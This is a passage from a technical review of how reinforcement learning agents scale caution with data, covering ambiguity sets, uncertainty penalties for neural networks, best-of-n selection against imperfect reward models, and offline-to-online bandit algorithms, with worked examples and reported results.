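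However, the right exponent depends on the measure of distance. Smirnova and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two distributions through the ratios of their probabilities. For a small radius ε, the worst distribution in a KL set lowers an average by about σ√(2ε), where σ is the standard deviation of the quantity being averaged, so the caution is proportional to the square root of the radius. With n = 10,000 observations, a radius of 1/√n lowers the average by 0.14σ, or 14 standard errors, while a radius of 1/n lowers it by 0.014σ, or 1.4 standard errors.

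The published proof treats the square root of the KL divergence as at most ε, but the set only limits it to √ε. With the correct bound, the argument supports a rate of N^(−η/2) for a small radius, so a designer who wants a loss of order 1/√N would need η = 1. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, a review by Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), likewise recommends a radius proportional to 1/n for KL and similar divergences. If the radius shrinks faster, the set no longer gives a satisfactory guarantee.

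Smirnova and colleagues' method also differs from a robust MDP because its sets contain alternative action probabilities for the policy, while the transition probabilities stay fixed. The agent evaluates the policy as if it took its worse actions more often. If the policy always takes the same action in a given state, the KL set contains only that policy, so the method adds no caution.

The proof also requires the radius to be zero in any state with fewer than t/S visits by round t, which is the average number per state. Without this condition, a single rarely visited state could keep the bound from shrinking. But the condition makes the agent least cautious where it has the least experience, which is the opposite of what a count-based penalty does.

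In experiments with two simulated walking robots, using C = 1 and η = 1/2, the final policies had about the same average return as those of a standard algorithm, but the standard deviation of their returns was 76% lower on one robot and 78% lower on the other. Lower variation is useful for a robot that should behave consistently. The experiments didn't test whether the agent's value estimates were true lower bounds.

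### Intervals that react to contradictory data

All the schedules so far depend only on how many observations the agent has. Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, describe intervals that also depend on whether new data agree with old beliefs. The agent keeps an interval for the probability of each transition, along with two strengths, a smaller and a larger one. These say how many observations the interval is worth. After N new visits, k of which led to a given next state, the agent updates that state's interval as follows:

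new lower end = (m × lower end + k) / (m + N)

new upper end = (m × upper end + k) / (m + N).

The agent normally sets m to the larger strength. If the observed share of any next state is above its interval, the agent sets m to the smaller strength when updating all the upper ends. If any share is below its interval, it does the same for all the lower ends. It then adds N to both strengths.

Suppose an expert puts the probability of one of three next states between 0.10 and 0.12, with strengths of 5 and 10. That state then comes next in 4 of 10 visits, while the observed shares of the other two states stay inside their intervals. The new lower end is (10 × 0.10 + 4)/20 = 0.25, and the upper end is (5 × 0.12 + 4)/15 = 0.31. The interval has moved towards the data and become almost three times as wide.

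This reaction weakens as the record grows, because the two strengths become nearly equal. If the same interval had strengths of 1,005 and 1,010, the same ten visits would move it to between 0.103 and 0.123 without widening it. Suilen and colleagues therefore cap the strengths for environments that may change.

As long as the data agree with the interval, its width after N visits is the initial width times m/(m + N). The width falls as 1/N, as in the imprecise Dirichlet model, which is faster than the sampling error falls. The next table starts with the interval used in the paper's experiments, from almost 0 to almost 1, with a larger strength of 10. It assumes a true probability of 0.5, a single update and normally distributed errors.

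| Visits | Width of interval | Standard error | Interval misses the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.158 | under 1% |
| 100 | 0.091 | 0.050 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 0.0099 | 0.016 | 75% |
| 10,000 | 0.0010 | 0.005 | 92% |

Suilen and colleagues note, citing earlier work, that the intervals converge to the true probabilities if the environment stays the same. This is compatible with the table, since an interval can exclude the true probability at almost every stage and still get closer to it.

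The experiments cover six small problems, including a 10 × 10 grid with traps, a bandit with 99 arms and a game of six bets, with 100 repetitions of each. In every problem, the method was the first to find an optimal policy, though intervals from Hoeffding's inequality were about as quick in two. Its worst-case predictions were the closest to the policies' real performance and were usually below it. Rectangularity may help explain why such narrow intervals gave mostly safe predictions, because the small reductions add up over the states a policy visits.

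In the comparison with Hoeffding's inequality, the paper's formula divides the width of each interval by the number of transitions in the model, but a valid correction would divide the error probability by that number. For the grid, which has 1,450 transitions, the formula gives intervals about 2,000 times too narrow. Good results with those intervals are therefore weak evidence of how properly corrected ones would perform.

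A further test swapped the transition probabilities of a 30-state chain partway through learning. With a ceiling on the strengths, the paper's method was the only one to find the optimal policy both before and after the change, and lower ceilings made it adapt faster.

### Wasserstein sets and the number of dimensions

L1 sets don't work when the next state is a list of continuous measurements, such as a robot's joint angles. The L1 distance between a finite sample and a continuous distribution is 2, however large the sample. KL sets around a sample have a similar problem, because they contain only distributions that reweight outcomes already in the sample.

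The Wasserstein distance avoids this by accounting for how close outcomes are to each other. It is the average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into another. A Wasserstein set can therefore include outcomes near the observed ones.

The obvious way to choose the radius is to make it large enough for the set to contain the true distribution with high probability. As Blanchet and colleagues explain, this leads to a radius of order n^(−1/d) for n samples of a d-dimensional outcome, when d is above 2. It takes about 1/r^d sample points to have one within a distance r of most places, so the typical distance from a new outcome to its nearest neighbour in the sample is of order n^(−1/d). Turning the sample distribution into the true one requires moving probability at least that far.

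With ten dimensions, n^(−1/10) is still 0.25 after a million observations, whereas 1/√n is 0.001. Halving the radius takes 1,024 times as much data.

Such a set is too cautious for the same reason as the standard L1 set, because it covers every loss function that varies smoothly with the outcome. A particular decision has only one loss function, whose average over n observations has an error of order 1/√n in any number of dimensions. If the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, the worst distribution in the set raises the average loss by at most L times the radius, so a radius of order 1/√n makes the caution shrink at the same rate as the error.

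Blanchet and colleagues describe a rule that picks the smallest radius for which the set of possible distributions contains, with a stated probability, at least one distribution with the same best decision as the true one. The true distribution can lie outside the set. In many regression problems, the radius acts as the weight on a familiar penalty for large coefficients, and the rule gives weights similar to those that statisticians already recommend.

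The faster rate, a radius of 1/√n, requires independent observations from the distribution that the agent will face. It also requires a decision that depends on a fixed number of parameters, a smooth loss, and a large sample. An agent that learns a very flexible value function, or needs one set that is safe for any value function, can't rely on this rate.

### What the radius should keep covering

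More training data teach an agent about its training environment, but they don't make that environment more similar to the one where it will be deployed. Blanchet and colleagues therefore distinguish two uses of ambiguity sets. A set that guards against sampling error should shrink to a point as the sample size n grows. When the set guards against a change in conditions, it reflects how much change the designer wants to withstand, and they note that choosing it isn't purely a statistical problem.

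An agent that faces both can add the two radii together. In the five-state example, suppose that the real transition probabilities may differ from those in training by an L1 distance of up to 0.1. The radius should then be

0.1 + √(17.5/n).

The fixed part becomes the larger one after about 1,750 observations, and more data then bring little further benefit. Even with unlimited data, the agent values the action at 2.8 instead of 3, which is too low if conditions don't change. Suilen and colleagues' intervals, by contrast, narrow to single probabilities, so in the long run they offer no protection against a difference that appears only after learning has ended.

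Luong and colleagues keep the two parts separate. Their agent allows for a fixed amount of change in the mix of situations and in the rewards, and it subtracts a confidence penalty that shrinks as the count grows. They prove that its loss relative to the policy with the best worst case falls as 1/√n. With more data, the agent approaches that policy rather than the one that would be best if nothing changed. Protection against a changing mix of situations also requires broader data, which must include every situation that could become more common.

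They tested the approach on data from a trial of aspirin and heparin in 19,435 stroke patients. The agent learned a treatment policy from most of the countries in the trial and was then tested on 2,002 patients from Australia, Austria, Czechia and the Netherlands. The reward was being alive and independent after six months. They based the allowance for a different mix of patients on how much the training countries differed from one another, and chose its final size by holding out groups of those countries in turn.

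The estimated success rate in the new countries was 43.4%, compared with 36.3% for the same pessimistic learner with both shift radii set to zero. The 90% interval for the difference runs from 1.2 to 11.5 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The comparison isolates the fixed part of the caution, since both learners subtracted a penalty for sampling error.

A wrong model can also keep the required radius from shrinking. If an agent centres its set on a systematically wrong forecast, the set must extend far enough to include the truth, and refitting the same kind of model to more data won't close that distance. Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu (2026), in *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, call the distance that remains a "nonvanishing robustness floor".

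The remedy uses outcomes held out from fitting the model. For each one, it computes the probability the model gave to a value at least as low. If the model is right, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and any unevenness shows where the model puts too much or too little weight. The method uses this pattern to move the centre of the set and change how it measures distance. The radius can then shrink towards zero as the estimate of the pattern improves. The proof assumes that the held-out outcomes follow the same distribution as the ones the agent will face, so the method can correct a bad model of the training environment but can't measure how deployment will differ.

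## Neural networks: estimating uncertainty without exact counts

Counts work only if the same states recur. When the state is a video game's screen image or a list of a robot's joint angles and speeds, an agent hardly ever meets exactly the same state twice. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) point out in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* that the count of a state is then almost always zero. A count-based penalty would be at its maximum nearly everywhere, so the agent couldn't tell a state that resembles its data from a completely unfamiliar one.

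Researchers have therefore looked for uncertainty signals that neural networks can produce. Such a signal should fall as the agent gathers similar observations. It should also be large where the agent's estimates are wrong, which is harder to achieve and test.

### Pseudo-counts from a density model

A density model learns from the states seen so far and assigns a probability to each possible state. Bellemare and colleagues measure how much a state's probability rises after one more visit to it. The probability rises much less for a familiar state than for a new one.

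Let ρ be the probability of a state before the extra visit and ρ′ the probability after it. If these were ordinary frequencies, with N visits to the state among n observations, they would satisfy

ρ = N/n and ρ′ = (N + 1)/(n + 1).

Treat N and n as unknowns. The equation on the left gives n = N/ρ. Substituting this into the other gives ρ′(N/ρ + 1) = N + 1, so

N = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ).

This N is the pseudo-count. For a state seen twice in 100 observations, ρ is 0.02 and ρ′ is 3/101, and the formula gives 2. If the agent visits a new state that resembles others it has seen, and the model then raises that state's probability from 0.010 to 0.012, the pseudo-count before the visit was about 5. An exploring agent adds a bonus proportional to 1/√N to its reward, and a pessimistic agent subtracts the same quantity.

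The penalty falls at the right rate only if the density model learns at the right rate. Suppose that after each observation the model moves its probability for a state a fraction α of the way towards 1 if that state occurred, and towards 0 if it didn't. The formula then gives N = ρ(1 − α)/α. The table shows the result for a state that makes up 1% of the data.

| Step size α | Pseudo-count after 10,000 observations | After 1,000,000 | Penalty 1/√N after 1,000,000 |
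|---|---|---|---|
| 1/n | 100 | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| 1/n^(2/3) | 4.6 | 100 | 0.1 |
| 0.001 throughout | 10 | 10 | 0.32 |

Only the step size 1/n reproduces the real counts. With 1/n^(2/3), the model's probabilities still converge to the true ones, as Bellemare and colleagues note, but the pseudo-count falls further and further behind the real count. With a constant step size, the penalty stops shrinking. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) therefore lists a decaying learning rate among the theory's requirements. The opposite failure, in which the model stops responding to new data, is more dangerous for a pessimistic agent because ρ′ then equals ρ, making the pseudo-count infinite and the penalty zero.

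Bellemare and colleagues tested the method on Freeway, an Atari game in which a chicken crosses a road. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero the first time it happened, and on average it grew linearly with the real count. The real counts were about 140,000 for the starting position and 1,285 for the far side, but the pseudo-counts were only a fraction of these, and the ratio between them was also wrong. Rescaling the penalty can correct a constant factor, but not one that differs between states. The pseudo-count for the far side also rose slightly during a period in which the chicken never crossed, because the screens from that period share features with those showing the chicken on the far side.

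The paper also gives a reason to keep the square root. Information gain, a rival measure of novelty, is at most 1/N, and Kolter and Ng had shown that exploration bonuses of that order shrink too fast to guarantee near-optimal behaviour.

### Counting codes instead of states

Another approach is to sort similar states and actions into groups and count the groups. Kim and Oh (2023), in *Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Count-based Conservatism*, start from a bound on the error of a learned model. If the true model is one of M candidates, the total variation distance between the estimated and true next-state distributions (half the L1 distance) is, with probability 1−δ, at most

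√(2 ln(M/δ)/n(s,a)).

One method estimates n(s,a) by attaching a small network to the network that predicts the next state. The small network compresses each state-action pair into a list of 16 to 80 numbers, each between 0 and 1, and rounding these numbers gives a binary code. The estimated count n̂ is the number of observations in the dataset with the same code. The agent subtracts β/√n̂ from each reward its model predicts, or β if the code never occurs in the dataset.

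On 8 × 8 gridworlds with 256 combinations of state and action, the codes reproduced the true counts exactly. This was an easy test because the states were already discrete. On 12 datasets from simulated robots, where no true counts exist, the method averaged 78.8, compared with 37.6 for MOPO, an earlier method that bases its penalty on its models' predicted noise. Kim and Oh chose β, the code length and the length of the imagined rollouts separately for each dataset. The scores are therefore evidence that a count penalty can work when tuned, but they don't establish that the counts match the model's error.

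Deliberately low and high counts were also tested, set half a standard deviation below or above the average over several networks. Low counts did best on data from a random policy, and high counts did best on data that included expert behaviour. This is because low counts increase the penalty on familiar actions while the penalty for unseen codes stays fixed, which makes unfamiliar actions relatively more attractive. The choice mattered little overall, since using one kind of count throughout gives averages between 76.5 and 78.0.

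Grouping can also cause errors. If a designer splits each of 20 measurements into ten intervals, there are 10²⁰ cells, and a million observations leave almost all of them empty. Two nearly identical states can also fall on opposite sides of a boundary. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) make these criticisms of earlier methods in *Efficient Anti-exploration via VQVAE and Fuzzy Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, and learn the groups from data instead. Their network describes each observation by a short list of labels, and the agent counts how often each list occurs. They report better results than earlier methods on most tasks in the same benchmark collection. To save memory, they store the counts in shared counters. If two lists use the same counter, the count can only be too high, which makes the penalty too small.

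### Random network distillation

Random network distillation measures how familiar a state is without using counts. A target network has random weights that never change, and a second network, the predictor, learns to reproduce the target's outputs on the states in the data. The predictor's error is small on states similar to those in the data and usually large on unfamiliar ones, so the agent can use the error as a bonus for exploring or as a penalty.

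The error falls as the predictor trains, but it doesn't necessarily track the number of observations. The target's output for a given state is always the same, so a flexible predictor can learn it from one example by training on that example many times. A state seen once and a state seen 1,000 times may then both have an error near zero, even though the estimate of average reward is about 32 times less accurate for the first. The error is therefore much more useful for detecting missing data than for measuring how much data there is.

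*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) describes a dispute over whether the method is useful for pessimism, citing one negative study and two positive ones. The paper's own experiments show that a predictor can fit too closely. The predictor is trained to reproduce the internal features of a reward model, a network that scores a language model's answers, and its errors are used to avoid answers that the reward model may have misjudged. The closest-fitting predictors, with a loss of about 0.127, led to a final accuracy of 78% to 80% on school mathematics problems, while simpler predictors with losses between 0.242 and 0.281 led to 81% or 82%. The closest-fitting predictors also reproduced the features of unusual answers, so the penalty on those answers fell even though the reward model had not improved.

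### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a set of networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Their predictions agree where the data determine the answer and spread out elsewhere. The agent can subtract a multiple of the predictions' standard deviation from their mean, as in a lower confidence bound.

*Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) analyses extremely wide networks whose disagreement comes only from their starting weights. Their formula implies that after one update the networks agree about any state and action in the data, even one observed only once. So in the earlier example of a bad arm with one lucky reward, every network would learn that same reward and the ensemble would show no uncertainty. Real networks fit their data less exactly, but they have the same tendency. Training each network on a different random resample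 of the data, called bootstrapping, makes the disagreement reflect sampling error as well.

The paper mainly addresses a mistake in how many methods train ensembles of value estimates. In each backup, every network is trained toward a target, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. These methods compute one pessimistic target, the mean of the ensemble minus its standard deviation, and train all the networks on it. Instead, each network can use its own estimate of the next value, and the method can subtract the standard deviation only at the end.

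A shared target can turn pessimism into optimism, because a neural network's estimates for different states affect one another. Lowering the target in one state can raise the estimate in another. Suppose the disagreement is 1 in state X and 2 in state Y, and each unit subtracted in Y raises the estimate in X by 0.8. With shared targets, the total penalty in X is

1 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.6,

which is a bonus of 0.6. With separate targets, the agent combines the errors before it takes their standard deviation. If the errors are independent, the penalty is √(1² + (0.8 × 2)²), or about 1.9. A standard deviation can't be negative, so this version never becomes a bonus.

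Ghasemipour and colleagues checked this with 1,000 simulations of small random datasets and linear value estimates. The shared target produced an optimistic bonus in 221 of them, not counting runs in which the values diverged. Each dataset had 25 observations of 60 measurements, so this is weak evidence of how common the problem is in practice. But on the hardest navigation tasks in standard benchmarks, separate targets did far better than well-tuned earlier methods. Approximations that save computation by not training a full network for each ensemble member did not match that performance.

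### How closely the disagreement tracks the error

The theory behind penalties on a learned model assumes access to a function u(s,a) that is at least as large as the distance between the learned and true dynamics. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a review of the field, calls this function an error oracle. With it, the penalized value is a guaranteed lower bound on the true value. Working methods replace the oracle with a heuristic, which can be a useful signal but doesn't guarantee that bound.

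In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) tested six of these heuristics on two simulated robots, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the one-legged Hopper. In one test, they trained models on data from one policy and measured the prediction error on data from others. For a harder test, they trained policies inside the models without a penalty and picked the five whose predicted returns were most inflated. They replayed those policies' imagined steps in the real simulator to find the true error.

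The table gives the rank correlation between penalty and error, which is 1 if the penalty puts all the errors in the right order.

| Penalty | HalfCheetah, other data | HalfCheetah, inflated policies | Hopper, other data | Hopper, inflated policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Largest difference between two models | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
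| Largest predicted noise (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Divergence of one model from the rest | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The best penalties rank the errors fairly well, but on HalfCheetah they do noticeably worse on policies that exploit the model, where a pessimistic agent needs them most. For calibration, the size of the penalty must also match the size of the error. The ordinary correlation, which depends on size, was only 0.52 to 0.64 for the ensemble standard deviation.

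Lu and colleagues also used the penalties to flag the worst 1% of errors. The ensemble standard deviation had an average precision of 0.25, so roughly three in four flagged steps were false alarms, but picking steps at random would have had a precision of only 0.01. The four penalties that ordered the errors well (the top three in the table and the ensemble's variance) were better at detecting errors in the dynamics than at detecting distance from the data. This can be an advantage, because a model may be accurate in places the data never reached, where a count-based penalty would still be high.

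A penalty based on the largest value in the ensemble can only grow as networks are added, even if the data stay the same. A penalty based on the standard deviation is much more stable, but it also includes the average noise that the networks predict for the next state. MOPO's penalty consists entirely of predicted noise. The benchmark robots move deterministically, so any noise a network predicts there reflects its own error. In an environment with real randomness, the part of the penalty due to noise would remain however much data the agent had.

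### Fixed penalty weights

Yu, Kumar and colleagues, in *COMBO*, argue that uncertainty estimates from deep networks can be unreliable, and a popular family of methods does without them. Conservative Q-learning adds a term to the usual training loss. As Hong, Kumar and Levine (2022) write it in *Confidence-Conditioned Value Functions for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, the term is

α × (average Q of the policy's actions − average Q of the actions in the data).

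Minimizing it lowers the values of actions the policy favours and raises the values of actions in the data. The weight α is a constant the designer picks.

A problem with a single state shows what this does. Let π(a) be the probability that the policy picks action a, and d(a) the action's share of the data. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

Q(a) = average reward of a − α(π(a)/d(a) − 1).

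The penalty depends on the action's share of the data, not on the number of observations. Suppose the policy always picks an action that makes up 1% of the data, and α is 0.005. The penalty is 0.495 whether the data contain 10 observations of the action among 1,000 or 10,000 among a million. The Hoeffding penalty falls from 0.387 to 0.012 between the same two datasets. The pessimism therefore persists as the dataset grows unless someone lowers α.

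Designers usually choose such weights by trying several and keeping the one whose policy scores best. Results from Lu and colleagues suggest how much the weight matters for ensemble penalties too. They used an automatic search to choose the type of penalty, its weight, the number of models and the rollout length for each of 12 robot datasets. The search selected the ensemble standard deviation for six of them, with weights from 0.99 to 37.28. Differences in the other settings explain part of that range, but a calibrated penalty should not need a weight 38 times larger on one dataset than on another. The search raised the average score to 65.2, from 34.2 for MOPO with its usual choice of weights. A rule that adjusted the weight automatically, with one target for all the datasets and longer rollouts than MOPO's, reached 49.0.

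The search used results on the real task to evaluate each setting, so the score of 49.0 better indicates what an agent with only stored data could achieve.

### Learning values for many confidence levels

Hong and colleagues' own method puts off the choice of how pessimistic to be until the agent is in use. Its value function takes the confidence level as an extra input. Q(s,a,δ) is the highest number that the true value exceeds with a probability of at least 1−δ, so a small δ means great caution. For problems with exact counts, each backup subtracts

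α√(ln(1/δ)/n(s,a))

and uses the next state's value at the same δ. The paper lets the backup pick any smaller δ if that gives a higher value, but since values rise with δ, it never does. During training, the method draws δ at random between 0 and 1, and one network learns all the levels. Moving from δ = 1% to δ = 50% cuts the penalty by 61%.

With neural networks, the method needs a replacement for n(s,a). Hong and colleagues tried to estimate it from the network's features and found that the estimates couldn't separate actions in the data from other actions in the same state. Estimates for states alone were more reliable:

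1/n(s) ≈ φ(s)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φ(s),

where φ(s) is the list of features for state s, and Φ stacks the features of all the states in the data. If every state had a feature of its own, this would be exactly 1/n(s). Doubling the dataset with the same mix of states halves it. The method uses it to scale the extra term from conservative Q-learning, which gives that term the dependence on counts that it lacked. The proof that the resulting state values are true lower bounds covers only problems with a finite list of states.

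Once in use, the agent checks each level of pessimism against its experience. A level is consistent if its value for a state and action is close to the reward that followed plus the discounted value of the next state. The agent favours the most consistent levels, so it can become bolder or more cautious without retraining.

In an 8 × 8 gridworld with lava, the agent slipped in an unintended direction 30% of the time during data collection but only 15% of the time after deployment, so shorter paths near the lava became worthwhile. Conservative Q-learning was too cautious with penalty weights of 0.2 or more. The adaptive agent became less conservative over ten episodes and found the better path.

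Results from 17 Atari games show the effect of adapting separately from the rest of the method. A score of 0 matches random play, and 100 matches a standard agent trained online.

| Data | Conservative Q-learning | Fixed confidence level | Adaptive level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% sample of a large dataset | 56.9 | 56.2 | 59.1 |
| 5% sample | 105.7 | 105.9 | 110.1 |
| First 10%, from early in training | 65.8 | 64.7 | 77.8 |

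The gains on the first two datasets are within the margin of error. On the third, which comes from weaker play, the adaptive version's 95% interval (69.1 to 87.2) is entirely above the fixed version's (62.7 to 67.9). This fits the method's purpose, since staying close to the data hurts performance most when the data are poor.

### Choosing the best of many answers

In the methods so far, caution falls as data accumulate, but it also has to rise with the number of options the agent compares. In best-of-n sampling, where a system generates n answers and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest, n can be in the hundreds.

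Suppose the errors in the scores are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows the average size of the largest error among N answers, which grows roughly as √(2 ln N). It also shows the multiplier √(2 ln(N/δ)) for δ = 5%, which is enough to keep all N lower bounds valid at once with at least 95% probability.

| Answers compared | Average largest error | Multiplier for valid bounds |
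|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.5 |

The reward model is no worse at N = 1,000 than at N = 10, but the system has more chances to find a mistake in it. If the reward model's errors fell as 1/√n, where n is the amount of training data, it would take 4.4 times as much data to bring the largest error among 1,000 answers down to the level for ten.

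Subtracting the same amount from every score wouldn't change which answer wins. A penalty helps when some answers have much less reliable scores than others, and such answers are more likely to appear as N grows. If 1% of answers are unusual ones that the reward model can't judge, the chance of having at least one is 5% among 5 answers, 39% among 50 and 99% among 500. One such answer can win if the reward model greatly overrates it.

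Yu and colleagues subtract the predictor's squared error, described above, from each score. They train the predictor on ordinary answers to school mathematics problems, so an unusual answer gets a large penalty. The next table shows accuracy for a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Each cell gives the best accuracy at any N, then the accuracy at N = 512.

| Selection by | School mathematics | Harder mathematics | Other reasoning tasks |
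|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Reward model minus penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Penalty only | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

Without a penalty, accuracy rises at first and then falls as N grows. On school mathematics problems, the penalty removes most of the fall. On the other two sets of problems, the penalty works best when the system ignores the reward model and returns the most ordinary answer, because the reward model's scores had become misleading and the penalty was too weak to compensate.

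A separate comparison of penalty weights on school mathematics shows that more caution is needed as N grows. A weight of 0 uses only the reward model, and a weight of 1 uses only the penalty. With a weight of 0.2, accuracy peaked at 79.5% and fell to 72.5% at N = 512. With a weight of 0.8, it fell only from 82.1% to 81.0%. The stronger penalty therefore raised the best accuracy by 2.6 points and the accuracy at N = 512 by 8.5 points. The choice of target also mattered. When a random target network replaced the reward model's features, no weight gave more than 74.9% at N = 512.

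Robots that choose among candidate actions have the same problem. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, ran a simulated robot arm on 60 tasks with safety rules, such as not touching a person's hand. A verifier predicted the result of each candidate action, and the researchers added errors to its predictions. In one test, the robot considered only actions that the verifier predicted to be safe. It still chose an unsafe action in 95 decisions with 5 candidates and, in the same situations, in 161 decisions with 75 candidates. A filter that relies on the verifier's predictions could not have caught these unsafe actions.

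Over all 60 tasks, going from 1 candidate to 75 still slightly raised the share completed safely, from 43.8% to 47.0%, compared with 49.8% for a perfect verifier. The harm was concentrated in particular tasks. In the hardest group involving people, with a verifier that exaggerated the arm's movements, safe completion fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75.

Khattar and colleagues also tried choosing at random among the candidates, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be picked. This limits the influence of any single overestimate and needs no measure of uncertainty. With 75 candidates, it raised safe completion by about 4 percentage points when the verifier misjudged how strongly the arm responds, and by about 1 point when the verifier misjudged where objects would be. The best degree of randomness differed for each type of error, so a designer would need to know how the verifier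 fails to set it well.

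## From stored data to live interaction

Many agents learn first from a stored dataset and then keep learning after deployment. An agent that stays as pessimistic as it was offline may never test the options its dataset covers poorly. If it becomes optimistic immediately, it may abandon good behaviour to test options that are mostly worse. How quickly its pessimism should shrink depends partly on how long it will be in use.

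### Short deployments and long ones

For a single decision, the LCB and UCB rules have about the same worst-case regret. Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari (2025), in *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning*, extend the comparison to a bandit agent that starts with m stored observations of K arms and then plays T rounds. They measure its regret against both the best arm and the logging policy. The logging policy is often the one an organization already uses, so a replacement should at least match it.

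The table gives the worst-case regret over all T rounds, leaving out constants and logarithms. m_min is the count of the least-tried arm, and W is the sum of the square roots of the arms' counts, divided by m.

| Compared with | Rule | T = 1 | T = m | T much larger than m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best arm | UCB | 1/√m_min | √(Km) | √(KT) |
| Best arm | LCB | 1/√m_min | m/√m_min | T/√m_min |
| Logging policy | UCB | 1/√m_min | at most √(Km) | at most √(KT) |
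| Logging policy | LCB | at most W | at most mW | at most TW |

For two arms with 900 and 100 stored observations, W is (30 + 10)/1,000 = 0.04, and the formulas give these values:

| Compared with | Rule | T = 1 | T = 1,000 | T = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best arm | UCB | 0.1 | 45 | 447 |
| Best arm | LCB | 0.1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Logging policy | UCB | 0.1 | at most 45 | at most 447 |
| Logging policy | LCB | at most 0.04 | at most 40 | at most 4,000 |

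With one round to play, UCB may pick the arm with 100 observations just because its estimate is less certain, even though there is no later round in which to use the new information. LCB does better against the logging policy because the highest lower bound is at least the average of the lower bounds, weighted by how often the logging policy picks each arm. A rarely tried arm has a large penalty but little weight in that average. If the penalty is c/√n, the weighted average penalty in the example is 0.9 × c/30 + 0.1 × c/10 = 0.04c.

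Over many rounds, LCB's regret can grow in proportion to T, because it may never return to a better arm that it rejected at the start. UCB's regret grows only as √T.

Sentenac and colleagues find that UCB has the better guarantees at every horizon when the stored observations are spread evenly over the arms. Pessimism helps most when the deployment is short and the data are uneven.

### The exploration budget

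An agent often doesn't know in advance whether its deployment counts as short, because that depends on the unknown values of the arms. Sentenac and colleagues propose an algorithm, OTO (for "offline-to-online"), that switches between the two rules according to a running budget.

It starts by setting a benchmark γ slightly below the highest lower bound in the stored data:

γ = highest initial lower bound − αβ, where β = W√(2 ln(K/δ)).

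Here δ is an error probability. The quantity β allows for how far the logging policy's true average may lie above the highest lower bound, and α is a constant that the designer chooses. In each round, the agent then does the following:

1. Compute an upper and a lower bound for every arm from the old and new data together. If an arm's lower bound was higher in an earlier round, keep the earlier one.
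2. Find the arm with the highest upper bound, which is the one UCB would play.
3. Compute the budget. For every past round in which the agent followed UCB, add the current lower bound of the arm it played, minus γ. Add the same difference for the arm UCB would play now. Then add αβ for every past round in which the agent followed LCB and for every round still to come after this one.
4. If the budget is positive, play the UCB arm. Otherwise, play the arm with the highest lower bound.

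An LCB round adds αβ to the agent's surplus because the arm it plays has a lower bound that exceeds the benchmark by at least that much. The agent can draw on this surplus to try arms that might be worse.

If the horizon is unknown, the agent first assumes a horizon of two rounds, then doubles it each time it runs past it. Each doubling adds future LCB rounds to the budget and can trigger a short burst of exploration. The agent must also reduce δ over time. Sentenac and colleagues divide it by t² in round t, much like the split described earlier for an unlimited number of checks.

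### A budget for two arms

Suppose that arm A has 900 stored observations with an average of 0.6, and arm B has 100 with an average of 0.55. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, δ is 0.0001, α is 0.2 and the agent has 250 rounds to play. The bounds at the start are:

| Arm | Average | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.526 | 0.674 |
| B | 0.550 | 0.327 | 0.773 |

LCB would play A and UCB would play B. The formula gives β = 0.178, so αβ is 0.0356 and γ is 0.490. The budget in the first round is

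(0.327 − 0.490) + 249 × 0.0356 = 8.70,

so the agent tries B. With only one round to play, the budget would be −0.163 and the agent would choose A.

If B keeps averaging 0.55, its lower bound stays well below the benchmark and each try uses up some of the budget, which runs out after 58 rounds. The agent then plays A for the other 192. Playing A does not rebuild the budget, because the budget already included the surplus from all the remaining rounds. If the new trials of B average 0.65 instead, B's lower bound rises fast enough to keep the budget positive, and the agent plays B throughout.

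The next table shows how often the agent tries B for different horizons, with δ unchanged.

| Rounds | B goes on averaging 0.55 | New trials of B average 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 19 | 22 |
| 250 | 58 | 250 |
| 1,000 | about 340 | 1,000 |

With 1,000 rounds, the budget never runs out in either case. The agent stops choosing the weaker B after about 340 tries only because UCB itself starts choosing A. The switch therefore depends on both the agent's earned reward and elapsed time, whereas a timetable fixed in advance would treat both versions of B alike.

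Over 250 rounds, if B is worth 0.55, the agent loses 2.9 units of reward, UCB loses about 11, and LCB loses nothing. If B is worth 0.65, LCB loses 12.5, and the agent and UCB lose nothing.

An agent that knows its horizon explores at the start and may become pessimistic later, the reverse of moving gradually from caution to boldness. Without a known horizon, the same agent would choose A for the first four rounds and try B in round 5, when its assumed horizon doubles to eight.

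### How much the guarantee promises

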